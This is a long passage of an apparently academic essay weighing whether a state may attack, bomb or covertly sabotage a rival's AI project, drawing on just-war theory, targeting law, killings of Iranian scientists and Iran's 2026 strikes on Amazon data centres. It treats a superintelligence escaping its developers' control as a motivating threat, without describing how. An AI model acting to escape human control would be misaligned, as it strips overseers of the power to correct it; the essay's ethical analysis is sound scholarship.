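Lee's objection to Buchanan and Keohane is that the target of preventive force has done nothing yet. McMahan develops this worry in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* with the case of a five-year-old whose genes give him a more than 99% chance of becoming a serial killer, whatever treatment he receives. Perhaps the state may lock the boy up for life to protect others, but he has committed no crime, so this would still wrong him, and the state would have to make his life as normal and happy as it could. In *Comment on Striking First*, his response to Doyle's book, McMahan applies the same principle to punishment, which he considers unjust without a crime.

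A preventive war would mostly kill people in the boy's position. A preventive attack kills soldiers on their bases, and rarely the leaders who are planning an aggressive war. The soldiers may know nothing of the plan, and some would have left the army before that war began.

McMahan describes three ways in which a person can become liable before attacking anyone:

- He commits an offence that makes a later attack more likely. A violent husband holds his wife captive, for example, and she reasonably fears that he will kill her.
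- He prepares an attack. In one case, a man knows that his enemy will soon be temporarily paralysed, and writes out a detailed plan to kill him in hospital.
- He firmly intends to attack, even if he has not begun to prepare. Others can rarely know this well enough to act on it.

B's developers do not plan or intend to attack, so at most the first of these could apply to them. If they had secretly disabled a safeguard that the law required, they would already have committed an offence that made a disaster more likely. Merely working on a powerful system is not an offence of that kind.

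McMahan thinks there is a strong case that the Osirak raid was legitimate prevention. He believes the raid killed nobody and considers this important, but it killed eleven people. The example therefore gives less support to a strike on an occupied building than he supposed.

In his later essay, McMahan is more willing to hold soldiers liable before a war. He requires that their government be about to order them to fight unjustly, that they chose to join the army when such an order was a foreseeable risk, and that they would obey it. Even someone who joined under pressure usually had some choice, so he may be liable, though to a lesser degree.

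Developers also chose their work, but a year before the feared disaster they still have many decisions to make. An engineer who would stop the training run at a clear warning sign is like a soldier who would refuse to fight, and McMahan does not think such a soldier is liable. He can use the record of many wars to show that nearly all soldiers obey orders, but A has no comparable record of how developers behave when a superintelligence starts to escape their control.

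In another respect, developers are closer to liability than soldiers in barracks, because an accident can happen without anyone making a further decision to do wrong. If the training run could already lead to an escape, the developers are more like the driver on the road. A would therefore have to know whether the danger came from what the developers were doing now or from what they might do later.

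### Small contributions and a machine that kills

If B loses control, an AI system will do the killing. This is awkward for Thomson's account, which was designed for people who are themselves about to kill. McMahan does not require a liable person to be the immediate cause of the harm. He thinks an official whose legal arguments made torture possible can be liable along with the torturer. But a murderer's mother is not liable merely for giving birth to him, because that is not the right kind of cause of what he does later. McMahan does not try to define the right kind.

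Developers resemble the official more than the mother, because they choose how to train the system and whether to release it. They also lack a defence that some suppliers of weapons have. In *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, Seth Lazar (2010) imagines a gunsmith who legally sells a gun to a man who then attacks his former boss. Lazar argues that McMahan's account counterintuitively makes the gunsmith liable too. But the attacker is far more responsible, since he chose to shoot. If the AI system is not a responsible agent, it can't bear responsibility as the attacker does, so the developers aren't shielded by the fact that a machine does the killing.

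If the fear is instead of domination, the developers would be closer to the gunsmith, because B's leaders would choose whether to use the system against other states.

Each developer's share of the responsibility might still be tiny. Lazar discusses McMahan's example of an innocent prisoner held by many guards, each only slightly responsible. McMahan thinks a rescuer might be allowed to kill a lone guard of this kind, but not a large number of them, because each death would contribute so little to the rescue. Lazar objects that a gang could then protect all its members by recruiting more. He thinks each killing should be judged against the whole harm that it is necessary to avert.

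Lazar's objection is strongest when every death is necessary, such as when each guard blocks the only way out. Killing one of a thousand engineers would not stop B's project, and B could quickly replace a technician. McMahan (2011) holds in *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War* that nobody is liable to be killed if killing her would be ineffective. A missile strike would delay the project by destroying chips, so the delay would be just as long if the building were empty.

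The engineers could still be liable to die as a side effect, but A would have to show that their deaths were unavoidable. A should accept some burden to spare them, for example by warning them to leave even if the warning made the strike less likely to succeed. Shannon Ford argues that when both sides could survive by sharing the burdens or risks, a defender must share them equally with someone who threatens her without being culpable. The more culpable the other person is, the less the defender has to bear.

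### Lazar's dilemma

Lazar argues that McMahan's account fails however much responsibility it requires for liability. If it requires little, most adults in a country that fights an unjust war are liable to attack, because they vote, pay taxes or once taught mathematics to a gunner. Their enemies could then justly wage something close to total war. If it requires a lot, even many soldiers are not liable, because they contribute little or reasonably believe that their cause is just. An army cannot tell which enemy soldiers are liable, so in practice it could never fight justly.

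Lazar gives an example of what the low bar for liability would permit. A victim of aggression can win a conventional war in which 20,000 innocent people on its own side die, or it can attack the aggressor's institutions and kill 90,000 civilians, 18,000 of them children. If all 72,000 adults are liable, their deaths do not count against the second plan, which then looks better because it kills 18,000 innocent people instead of 20,000.

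If the bar for liability were low, the people liable to be harmed over an AI project would include the workers who make its chips, the company that supplies its electricity, its shareholders, and perhaps the customers whose subscriptions pay for training. Some of them may live in A. If the bar were high, only a few executives and senior researchers would be liable, and a missile aimed at a data centre could not single them out.

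McMahan replies that liability depends not only on how responsible a person is, but also on how much harm is likely, how much she contributes to it, and how much harming her would reduce it. A taxpayer contributes almost nothing, and killing her would not reduce the harm. A soldier who goes armed into a war zone makes it significantly more likely that an innocent person will die. McMahan therefore concludes that most soldiers on the unjust side are liable and most civilians are not. Slight responsibility can be decisive when one of two people must die and nothing else important distinguishes them, but choosing whether to bomb a city is not such a case.

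Lazar doubts that slight responsibility is ever enough to make someone liable to be killed. He calls a sudden, painful death "a profoundly disproportionate response to innocent inadvertence". One can agree with him about the researcher and still think that a reckless executive is liable.

McMahan's reply works less well for an AI project than for an army. Armies put their most dangerous members where the enemy can reach them, but AI researchers can run experiments from an office in another city, so the people inside a data centre are mostly technicians, guards and cleaners. A strike there would tend to kill the people least responsible for the danger. A should therefore assume that most of them are not liable.

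### If only a lesser-evil justification remains

A could still argue that killing people who are not liable would prevent something far worse. McMahan considers this a weaker justification than liability. A defender may be allowed to kill several liable attackers to save one innocent person. If the people she kills are not liable, she must save more lives than she takes, and substantially more if she kills them as a means of averting the harm rather than as a side effect. Because preventive war causes certain deaths to avert uncertain ones, McMahan thinks only harms of "near-apocalyptic" size could justify it on this ground.

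Human extinction is a harm of that size, so loss of control is one of the few dangers that could qualify. A rival's economic or military lead does not qualify. But on the hypothetical figures, the strike would be much more likely to start a war than to avert the disaster. The people killed in that war would not be liable to be harmed, even if every engineer in the building were.

A further argument for the strike draws on McMahan (2018), who denies that a lesser-evil justification can cover killing one innocent person to save another, except perhaps when the person killed would unavoidably die soon anyway. If A is right, B's engineers would otherwise die in the disaster along with everyone else, so a strike would shorten their lives only a little. But if A is wrong, which is much more likely on these figures, a strike would shorten their lives by decades.

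People who are not liable may also fight back. McMahan imagines a pilot in a just war who is about to bomb a military target, knowing that the blast will kill civilians in a neighboring neutral country. The pilot may be justified, but he would still wrong the civilians, and McMahan thinks they may shoot him down. By the same reasoning, B's engineers could defend themselves against a justified strike. McMahan would have disinterested outsiders stay out of such a conflict, but B's government is not disinterested when its own citizens are under attack, so A could not treat B's attempt to shoot down the missiles as a new act of aggression.

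A would also owe compensation. Buchanan and Keohane would make a state pay if its claims turned out to be false. If A had only a lesser-evil justification, it would owe compensation even if it was right about the project, because it would have killed people who had done nothing to lose their rights. It could pay the injured and the families of the dead.

McMahan gives the example of someone who steals insulin to save a stranger in a diabetic coma. The theft is justified, but the thief owes the owner compensation, unless the owner waives it or the diabetic offers to pay. If A's strike had saved everyone on Earth, other states would likewise have reason to help pay the compensation. But they could never be sure it had saved them, so A should expect to pay alone.

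The attacking state would have a financial motive to declare afterwards that everyone it killed was liable. It should therefore have to set aside compensation before the strike for every person who might be in the building, and prove liability to an independent body before withholding any of it.

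## Whether AI researchers and data centres may be attacked

Under the law of targeting, whether a person may be attacked depends on their "function or conduct", not on blame, according to an article on the killing of Iran's supreme leader in Just Security, an American law forum. A reckless executive at B's project might therefore be morally liable to harm and still be legally protected from attack. A conscript may be attacked even if he hates the war he is fighting in.

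### When the law of targeting applies

The rules on targeting belong to the law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law. They are separate from the UN Charter's ban on force, and they bind an aggressor and its victim equally. A's strike could therefore hit only lawful targets and still be illegal because A had no right to use force.

A and B are at peace, but a missile strike would itself start an armed conflict between them. Lawyers disagree about whether the law of armed conflict governs that first attack or only what follows. Marten Zwanenburg, a professor of military law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Select IHL Issues Arising from the Israel-Iran Conflict* (2025) that it governs the first attack too.

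Outside armed conflict, human rights law forbids arbitrary killing. State agents may generally kill someone only if strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat, which rules out killing an engineer a year before a feared accident. Criminal laws against murder also protect scientists like everyone else, as Meisels (2014) points out in *Assassination*.

A government that wants to kill a rival's scientists therefore has a reason to claim that it is already at war. The Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Operation “Rising Lion”* (2026) claims that Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 was part of an armed conflict that had lasted for years. The Israeli military's *The Legality of Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) makes the same claim about the war that began in February 2026. Zwanenburg doubts the claim about 2025, because by then Israel and Iran had gone more than six months without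 fighting each other directly. A could not make this argument, because it has never exchanged fire with B.

### Which people an army may target

In an armed conflict, an army may attack members of the enemy's armed forces at almost any time, including scientists in uniform. It may not deliberately attack civilians unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC, issued guidance in 2009 on what counts as direct participation. An act must meet three conditions:

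- **Threshold of harm:** the act is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects.
- **Direct causation:** the act would cause the harm in one step, or is an integral part of a specific military operation that would.
- **Belligerent nexus:** the purpose of the act is to help one side in the conflict by harming the other.

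Someone who passes intelligence to attacking troops meets all three criteria. Scientists who design weapons and workers who make ammunition usually fail the second, because they only build up an army's capacity to do harm. An army may still bomb an ammunition factory, but it must count the workers as civilians when it judges whether the expected deaths would be excessive.

The experts the ICRC consulted disagreed about extreme cases. Some doubted that civilians whose expertise might decide a war, such as the nuclear weapons experts of the Second World War, should keep this protection. Michael Schmitt, a law professor who took part in the meetings, defends a broader test in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), based on how critical a person's work is to the use of force against the enemy. He also cites a rule of thumb from Hays Parks, a US Army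 lawyer, that a civilian is more likely to be a lawful target if the government would exempt him from military service because his present job is more valuable to the war.

Many governments would exempt their best AI researchers for that reason, so Parks's rule could expose many of these researchers to attack in wartime. But even Schmitt insists on the third condition. He thinks a scientist must be working to produce or use a weapon, and that doing research that merely turns out to be useful for one is not enough. An engineer building a commercial assistant does not meet this condition, however dangerous the assistant may be. Fear of an accident cannot make B's developers participants in a war either, because an accident would not help B against A. An employee who adapted a model to select targets for a particular attack might well be a participant.

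The legal test can also be harsher than the moral one. Schmitt thinks a scientist whom the government forces to work on a nuclear weapon is still taking a direct part in hostilities. The threat of prison might excuse her morally, but it would not legally protect her from attack.

### The killings of Iranian scientists

Governments have targeted nuclear scientists since the Second World War. Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, by two political scientists, reports nearly 100 cases from 1944 to 2025, counting captures, threats and injuries as well as killings. Attackers killed ten scientists in Iran's nuclear programme between 2007 and early June 2025. The best known was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, widely regarded as the programme's architect, who was shot dead with a remotely operated machine gun in November 2020. Many people blame Israel for his death.

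In June 2025 Israel killed scientists openly, while its aircraft were bombing nuclear sites. Its military initially said it had killed nine scientists and experts, and later reports put the number at 14 or more. The dead included Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, a former head of Iran's atomic energy agency, who had survived a car bomb in 2010.

The two governments describe the victims differently. The Israeli paper, published in JUSTICE (2026), says that some were military scientists and that others worked on developing and assembling nuclear weapons for a defence ministry organisation. It argues that the second group were directly participating in hostilities because their rare expertise could have decided the conflict. Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists scientists among the civilians whom Israel deliberately attacked. Israel has not published the intelligence that would show what each person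 was doing.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the killings were lawful. Schmitt leans towards thinking they were but says he lacks the facts to decide. Zwanenburg concludes that they seem to have been unlawful, and doubts that any scientist today contributes as much as Robert Oppenheimer did to the first atomic bomb. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025) calls the deliberate killing of civilian scientists a war crime. Most of the experts at the ICRC's meetings would have treated such scientists as protected from attack. Israel's argument therefore depends on a minority reading of the law as well as on secret evidence.

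Meisels is more willing than most lawyers to consider such killings. She accepts that there are powerful moral arguments against assassination, but thinks weapons scientists may sometimes be morally liable to attack. A writer in Small Wars Journal asks why, if a state may kill scientists to frighten their colleagues, it may not also kill the laboratory's builders, the drivers who supply it, or the scientists' families.

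In *Individual Liability in War* (2012), Jeff McMahan distinguishes killing someone to remove a threat she poses from killing her to influence other people. He thinks the second needs a stronger justification, and that a person may have to be culpable to be liable to be killed for that purpose. If so, an AI researcher who sincerely and reasonably believed her work was safe would not be liable to be killed as a warning to others. Her family would not be liable either, since they have done nothing.

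Killing scientists is also probably ineffective. Political scientists at Georgia Tech think it may delay a nuclear programme but is unlikely to end one, because Iran may have thousands more nuclear experts and the dead become martyrs. Tobey (2012), in *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets*, suggests that governments attempt it out of desperation when they see no diplomatic or military option. Killing AI researchers would probably achieve even less, because many people outside any one project know how to train models. Attacks could also kill or drive away the people most able to make the project safe.

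### When a building is a military objective

Attackers must also distinguish civilian objects from military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it passes both parts of a test in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty whose definition governments accept even if they have not joined it:

1. By its nature, location, purpose or use, the object makes "an effective contribution to military action".
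2. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

"Use" means an object's present function, and "purpose" means its intended future use. On the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt about an object's status must treat it as civilian.

Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* gives the fullest analysis of when data centres may be attacked. It explains that a building can be a target only if that particular building serves the army or is about to, so a contract between its owner and the army is not enough. A data centre that processes military intelligence would qualify, but one that only holds personnel files for park rangers would not. A data centre also does not become a target merely because developers once trained a military model there.

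| In an armed conflict | Usual status | What could make it a lawful target |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Civilians | Membership of the armed forces, or direct participation in hostilities |
| Other company staff, such as cleaners | Civilians | The same, though their jobs rarely involve either |
| Cluster used for training | Civilian object | Training or running military systems, or firm plans to do so |
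| Shared commercial cloud | Civilian object | Military use of that particular data centre |
| Chip factory | Civilian object | Making chips for weapons or other military equipment |
| Power station | Civilian object | Supplying electricity for military operations |

The US government interprets the first part of the test more broadly, to include objects that help an enemy sustain its war, such as oil exports that pay for weapons. Most other governments and the ICRC reject this interpretation, partly because it would cover almost any profitable industry, including AI companies that pay a lot of tax.

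Even when a building is a lawful target, the attacker must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Attacking a nuclear power station calls for particular care because it could release radiation. This could matter for AI because several American technology companies have agreed to buy nuclear power for their data centres.

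Shared data centres make these judgments harder. Suppose an army rents 5% of a data centre's servers, and banks and hospitals use the rest. In the American and Israeli view, the whole building is a military objective, and the attacker may ignore the damage to the civilian servers. In the ICRC's view, the attacker must count that damage and consider less destructive ways of reaching the army's servers. If the army keeps copies of its data elsewhere, the advantage of bombing the building may be too small to justify much civilian harm.

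Both views require the attacker to count foreseeable deaths and injuries outside the building, such as the deaths of patients whose hospital lost its records. Mere inconvenience doesn't count. Lawyers haven't settled whether a loss of service counts when nobody is physically hurt, or whether data is an "object". If it isn't, a strike could erase the records of thousands of businesses and the attacker would have to count only the damaged servers.

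An attacker can rarely know everything that runs in a commercial data centre, and the law holds it responsible only for harm it could foresee. Morally, however, this uncertainty is a reason for more caution, because an attacker who cannot find out whether hospitals depend on the data centre risks killing their patients.

Governments must also take feasible steps to protect their own civilians from attack. South Korea keeps sensitive defence data in a dedicated data centre, so when North Korean hackers attacked it, they did not disrupt civilian services. If B trained military models on a public cloud, it would be partly responsible for the danger to the cloud's other users, but A would still have to count the harm to them.

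### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A drone also damaged a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, though it may have struck something nearby. Asia Times (2026) describes the attacks as the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime.

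AWS confirmed that the strikes caused structural damage, fires, power cuts, and water damage from fire suppression. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that they impaired two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's UAE region and one in its Bahrain region. Customers normally rely on another group in the same region if one fails, so their usual backups failed when two were lost at once.

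Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank, three large banks in the UAE, reported outages. So did the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, the data company Snowflake and the ride-hailing service Careem. People also had trouble using food-delivery apps. The data centres in the UAE were still not working normally on 11 March. Some of the affected businesses had no presence in the Gulf and did not know that their data passed through it.

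Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security points out that an attacker has to establish a target's role before it strikes, so this explanation counts against Iran. As a further justification, state media claimed that the US military was using AI systems hosted by AWS, including Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. Iran said it had also hit Microsoft facilities, which Microsoft denied.

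Iran then threatened many more companies. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology targets in the region. The Abu Dhabi AI company G42 was one of two non-American firms on it. The Intercept (2026) reports that Iran called such sites "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". On 31 March, Iranian state media named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Oracle, Intel, HP, IBM, Cisco, Dell, Palantir and Nvidia, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*. Naming a company does not show that any particular building is a military objective, and Apple's offices do not become military objectives because another company's servers help an army.

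Press reports say that American forces used Claude, which AWS hosts, but no public report establishes that they used the data centres Iran hit. Responsible Statecraft goes further than this evidence when it writes that the cloud hosting Gulf banks was also processing targeting data for the war. American rules generally require contractors to keep the military's data in the United States or on American bases, but an army that needs fast answers from an AI system has a reason to run it nearby.

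Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful if the data centres had no military use, but that outsiders cannot yet judge this definitively. In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, Moffet and Travers (2026) call the strikes likely war crimes. In *Bombing Clouds*, Buzatu (2026) accepts that commercial data centres may sometimes be military objectives when they support military AI. A lack of public evidence of military use does not prove that these data centres were purely civilian. But Iran had to resolve any serious doubt before attacking, and by its own account it had not.

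The same rules apply to Iran's enemies. Moffet and Travers report that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. They lack the information to say whether the bombings were war crimes, but warn that these strikes too may have been indiscriminate.

The owners may never receive compensation. Abuwasel cites a 1923 case in which a tribunal ruled that the United States did not have to pay a British company whose telegraph cables it had cut during its war with Spain. The company had carried official Spanish messages. That ruling concerned a legitimate act of war, so A could not rely on it if its strike was unlawful from the start.

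### A strike to stop a training run

Iran claimed that the computers it was attacking were helping its enemies fight. Even if that were true, it would not support A's case for an attack, because A wants to stop B from finishing a model.

B's data centre does not contribute to military action if B is at peace and its developers are training a commercial model. A could start a war by bombing the data centre, but that would not make it a military objective. Preventing an accident is not a military advantage either, even if the accident could kill everyone.

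A would have a better argument if B's armed forces planned to use the finished model in a war against A, because the law counts intended future use as "purpose". The law of targeting therefore permits a strike to prevent domination more readily than a strike to prevent an accident. The moral case is often stronger for preventing an accident, since it could cause human extinction, one of the few harms that might justify killing people who are not liable. That is a reasonable argument for a new legal rule, but the existing rule protects civilians everywhere from governments that expect a disaster, and most such governments would be wrong.

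### Munitions or food

The ICRC treats weapons makers and people who feed soldiers alike, since both contribute to a war only indirectly, but many philosophers have distinguished them. Michael Walzer argued that munitions workers make what soldiers need to fight, while farmers make what soldiers, like everyone else, need to live. He would allow attacks on munitions workers in their factory if there were no other way to stop production, but not in their homes.

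In *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War*, Cécile Fabre (2009) questions this contrast because soldiers need both food and guns to fight. If people are liable to attack because they help an unjust army, it is not obvious why a farmer who supplies that army should be safe. McMahan and Fabre both protect most civilians for a different reason, which is that each one usually contributes very little.

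Sartorio (2020), in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, challenges that defence. If an act either is or is not a cause of a harm, a civilian cannot escape liability by claiming to be only a small cause. Her defence would have to rest on something else, such as how much she knew or how easily she could have refused. Bazargan (2017), in *Noncombatant Immunity and War-Profiteering*, argues that people such as war profiteers can be liable even without contributing. That argument could apply to an AI company's shareholders, who profit from the risk whether or not their money pays for the dangerous work.

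A researcher who designs B's training run is more like a munitions worker than a farmer, because the model she helps to make is the source of the danger. The power company is more like the farmer, since it sells the project the same electricity it sells to homes. Chipmakers are in between, because their most advanced chips are specialised for AI but hospitals and banks use them too.

The comparison with munitions workers is also limited, because they know their products are for killing people, whereas B's developers expect theirs to be safe and useful. A safety researcher on the project is more like someone who fits safety catches to guns. Even if Walzer's argument applied to both groups, it would justify attacking them only at work, not assassinating them at home, and only if A could not stop the project otherwise.

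### Bombing an empty building

A could avoid killing most of these people by announcing the strike and giving them time to leave. The law of armed conflict requires an effective warning before an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one. Israel gave warnings before some of its strikes on Iran in 2025, according to Völkerrechtsblog.

The strongest moral objection to the strike is that it would kill people who are not liable. If A gives a warning and everyone leaves, that objection no longer applies. Destroying property is a far less serious wrong than killing, and A could compensate the owners.

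A warning might also reduce the danger of war. On 23 June 2025 Iran gave notice before firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar. Nobody died, and a ceasefire with Israel and the United States began the next day. But Iran was retaliating by striking a military base, in a war both sides wanted to end. B might react differently to losing its most valuable data centre.

An empty civilian data centre is still a civilian object, and destroying it is still a use of force that the UN Charter forbids. Customers could lose services they depend on, as Amazon's customers did in the Gulf, and an hour's notice would not give a hospital time to move its systems. If guards refused to leave, or B ordered engineers to stay, A would have to call off the strike or kill people it had promised to spare.

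A warning could also defeat the purpose of the strike, because B's developers could copy the partly trained model to another site before they left. A short warning gives them less time to do that but also gives everyone else less time to reach safety.

The least objectionable strike would therefore hit a data centre used only for training, after a warning long enough for everyone to leave, and early enough that B would gain little by saving the model. Few sites may fit that description, since companies often use the same chips to train models and to serve customers. A's evidence would also be weakest at that stage.

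## Whether covert sabotage can be legitimate

State A could secretly spoil B's training run without killing anyone, and it would not have to warn people to leave the building. But secrecy would keep A's legislators from questioning the decision and would keep B from disputing the evidence or claiming compensation.

### The publicity condition

The publicity condition requires that a government could openly state a policy and the reasons for it to the people it affects. Its best-known source is Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795), which holds that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is "incompatible with publicity". Kant thought that if a plan would fail as soon as people learned its principle, the reason must be that the principle threatens them with injustice.

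One of Kant's own examples is preventive war. He asks whether weaker states may attack a neighbour that has grown formidable, on the assumption that it will oppress them because it can. He answers that they may not, because announcing such a policy would lead the stronger state to attack first and so bring on the harm they feared. Similarly, if A announced that it would attack any rival close to superintelligence, B might hide its project and speed it up.

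Kant's test applies to the principle behind an act, not to each act, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains. Police who announced the date of a raid on the mafia would find nobody to arrest, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. Likewise, A could never publish a plan to sabotage B's data centre next Tuesday, but it could publish a policy of disabling projects that would probably kill everyone, once talks had failed. Kant doesn't settle how general the principle should be, so a government can make almost any operation pass by describing it vaguely. He also admits that a state with far more power than its rivals has no need to hide its plans, so passing the test does not prove that a policy is just.

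It is also unclear why failing the test should prove a policy unjust. The philosopher David Luban argues in *The Publicity Principle* (1996) that failure counts against a policy only if those who would thwart it have at least partly justifiable grounds for doing so. The mafia's members have no such grounds. B's engineers have good grounds for protecting their work, since they have threatened nobody and reasonably believe their system is safe, but they would not if they were knowingly risking everyone's lives. The test therefore cannot replace a judgment about whether B is doing wrong.

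John Rawls, writing about the institutions of a single society, made stronger demands. Citizens should know the rules they live under and know that others know them too. Officials should justify political power with publicly available evidence and with reasons that all citizens could reasonably be expected to endorse. Applying these demands to B's citizens would extend them beyond a single society, but one reason to do so is that B's citizens would bear the consequences of A's decision.

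People who object to covert action on grounds of publicity may be demanding any of three things:

- The policy must be public. The government says in advance when it would sabotage a foreign project, and why.
- The particular operation must be public. The government says what it is doing before it acts, or while it acts.
- The government must disclose the operation later, so that others can judge it.

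Covert sabotage could meet the first demand, because A could publish the conditions under which it would disable a project, and the evidence it would require, without revealing any operation.

No covert operation can meet the second demand, but the police raid shows that this demand is too strict. However, a raid becomes public once the police break down the door, and the suspects can then challenge it in court. After covert sabotage, by contrast, B might never learn why its model turned out badly. The comparison justifies keeping the time and means secret beforehand, but not hiding the act permanently.

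A could meet the third demand only if someone other than the officials who ordered the sabotage could make those officials disclose it. An operation designed to stay secret forever fails even this lenient version of the condition.

### What secrecy can prevent

Covert sabotage may save many lives if the alternative is a missile strike. Colby (1989), a former director of the CIA, argues that even in peacetime a democracy "must have and respect some secrets". He would judge covert action by whether it serves self-defence and is proportionate. Both tests are sensible, though A's fear of an accident does not fit the self-defence test.

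Secrecy can also make it easier for the victim not to retaliate. The political scientist Austin Carson shows in his 2018 book *Secret Wars* that rival governments sometimes hide the same facts from the public. Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft in the Korean War, and American leaders knew but kept quiet because they feared publicity would bring pressure for a wider war. Israel's silence after it bombed Syria's reactor may have helped Syria avoid responding. If A's sabotage stayed out of the news, B's leaders could likewise choose not to retaliate without looking weak.

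But this works only if B's leaders want to avoid a war and the sabotage stays secret. A leak months later could force them to respond to the sabotage and explain why they had kept quiet about it.

A third reason for secrecy is to protect sources. A spy inside B's project might face execution if A published what she had reported. A therefore has a good reason to withhold her report, and perhaps to conceal the operation's existence while she is in danger. But A can publish its general policy without revealing anything about her.

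The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick offered a more radical defence, arguing that an act could be right if done secretly and wrong if done openly, because others would copy an open act in cases where it did harm. A secret act of sabotage might similarly avert a disaster without encouraging other states to sabotage whatever they disliked. Sidgwick added that the doctrine itself should stay fairly secret. A government that followed his advice would have to mislead its own citizens about when it thought covert action was justified, so they could not correct it if it was wrong.

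Some objections to covert action have little to do with secrecy. Berkowitz and Goodman's *The Logic of Covert Action* observes that assassination attempts and interference in foreign elections would have caused controversy even if governments had carried them out openly. Likewise, a state that has no right to disable a foreign AI project would not gain that right by acting openly.

### What secrecy makes worse

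John Stuart Mill argued that merely having to account for one's conduct is a strong inducement to act in a way one can defend. Officials who act secretly face less scrutiny beforehand, so they are under much less of that pressure. They may know more than the public, but Luban argues in the Stanford entry that this justifies secrecy only if leaders really are wiser than the people they govern. Officials with access to secret evidence can still misjudge it, as the case against Iraq's weapons programme showed.

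A government can also defend a policy by citing evidence that nobody else may see. In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, Sagar cites Alberto Gonzales, the US attorney general, who said that warrantless surveillance had helped protect Americans from terrorist attacks but that he could not give examples. Citizens could not check his claim. Sagar adds that they can't disbelieve every such claim, because they let the government keep secrets on the assumption that some information must stay hidden.

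*Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* asks whether a democracy's secret uses of power can have democratic authority. Such authority is supposed to give people a reason to accept a decision whatever its content. But people cannot accept or challenge a decision they don't know about.

The victim may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, someone broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders turned out to be two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli.

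AI projects would add a further source of error, because training runs can fail without sabotage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 5% chance of ruining a given run, and that a run left alone has a 20% chance of failing anyway. The overall chance of failure is then 24%, and only about a fifth of failures are due to sabotage, so B would usually be wrong if it blamed A whenever a run failed.

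B might do so all the same. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2025) models a government that wants to deny a covert action to an audience that would disapprove of it. If direct evidence would rarely come to light, the audience assumes the government was behind any convenient success and punishes it as if there were proof, so the government needs a cover story. In a tense rivalry over AI, A could therefore face retaliation for sabotage it never carried out.

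Covert cyber operations can also harm people in countries that have no part in the dispute. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence released the destructive program NotPetya against Ukraine. It spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and the White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion. A more careful attacker might do less harm, but outsiders cannot question the attacker's precautions if they don't know about the operation.

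Secrecy also makes abuse easier to repeat. Beitz (1989) concludes in *Covert Intervention as a Moral Problem* that American covert operations are often manipulative and sometimes anonymous. He asks whether any form of accountability could keep officials from misusing the power to conduct them. A Senate committee that investigated the CIA in the 1970s had similar doubts and described a "basic tension" between covert operations and constitutional government.

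The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert American attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War, and only six overt ones. About 40% of the covert attempts brought a US-backed government to power. These figures suggest that leaders who can act secretly will intervene in many cases where they would not do so openly, and will often fail. They don't prove that secrecy caused the attempts, since leaders may have chosen it because open action seemed too dangerous. The comparison with sabotage is also imperfect, because overthrowing a government is far more ambitious than spoiling a training run.

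### A threat that rivals must know about

MAIM requires both publicity and secrecy. Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's "readiness to maim must be common knowledge", so that nobody misreads an attack. But they also recommend some forms of sabotage because these leave few signs and cause little diplomatic trouble.

A state can display its nuclear missiles without making them less dangerous, but if state A showed state B how it would sabotage B's AI project, B would fix the weakness. A therefore has to convince B that it is capable of sabotage without revealing the method. B may doubt the claim, and A may be tempted to carry out an operation just to prove it.

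Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution", because a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back no matter who might carry it out. This is plausible, but they also want to use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. B will miss that warning if it thinks its model failed by accident. If B detects sabotage but doesn't know who was responsible, it cannot ask them what would make them stop.

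A could tell B's leaders privately. Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in 2017 that governments use covert action to show resolve to rival leaders, who can detect it when the public cannot. Telling B's leaders privately would make A's threat clearer and might still leave B room not to retaliate. But B's government would know more about A's policy than A's own voters did, and third countries would know nothing about a confrontation that could draw them in.

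Kant proposed a second principle, that a policy agrees with both justice and politics if it can succeed only when it is public. This might seem to favour MAIM, since a threat deters nobody unless it is known. But a gangster who demands protection money also needs his victims to know about the threat, so the principle can't be right as it stands.

Hendrycks and Khoja predict that once officials understand superintelligence, states will find it easy to justify sabotage to their own public and to other governments. If so, A has little reason to hide its policy. Otherwise, A would be relying on a principle that it expects the people affected to reject.

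### Force short of war

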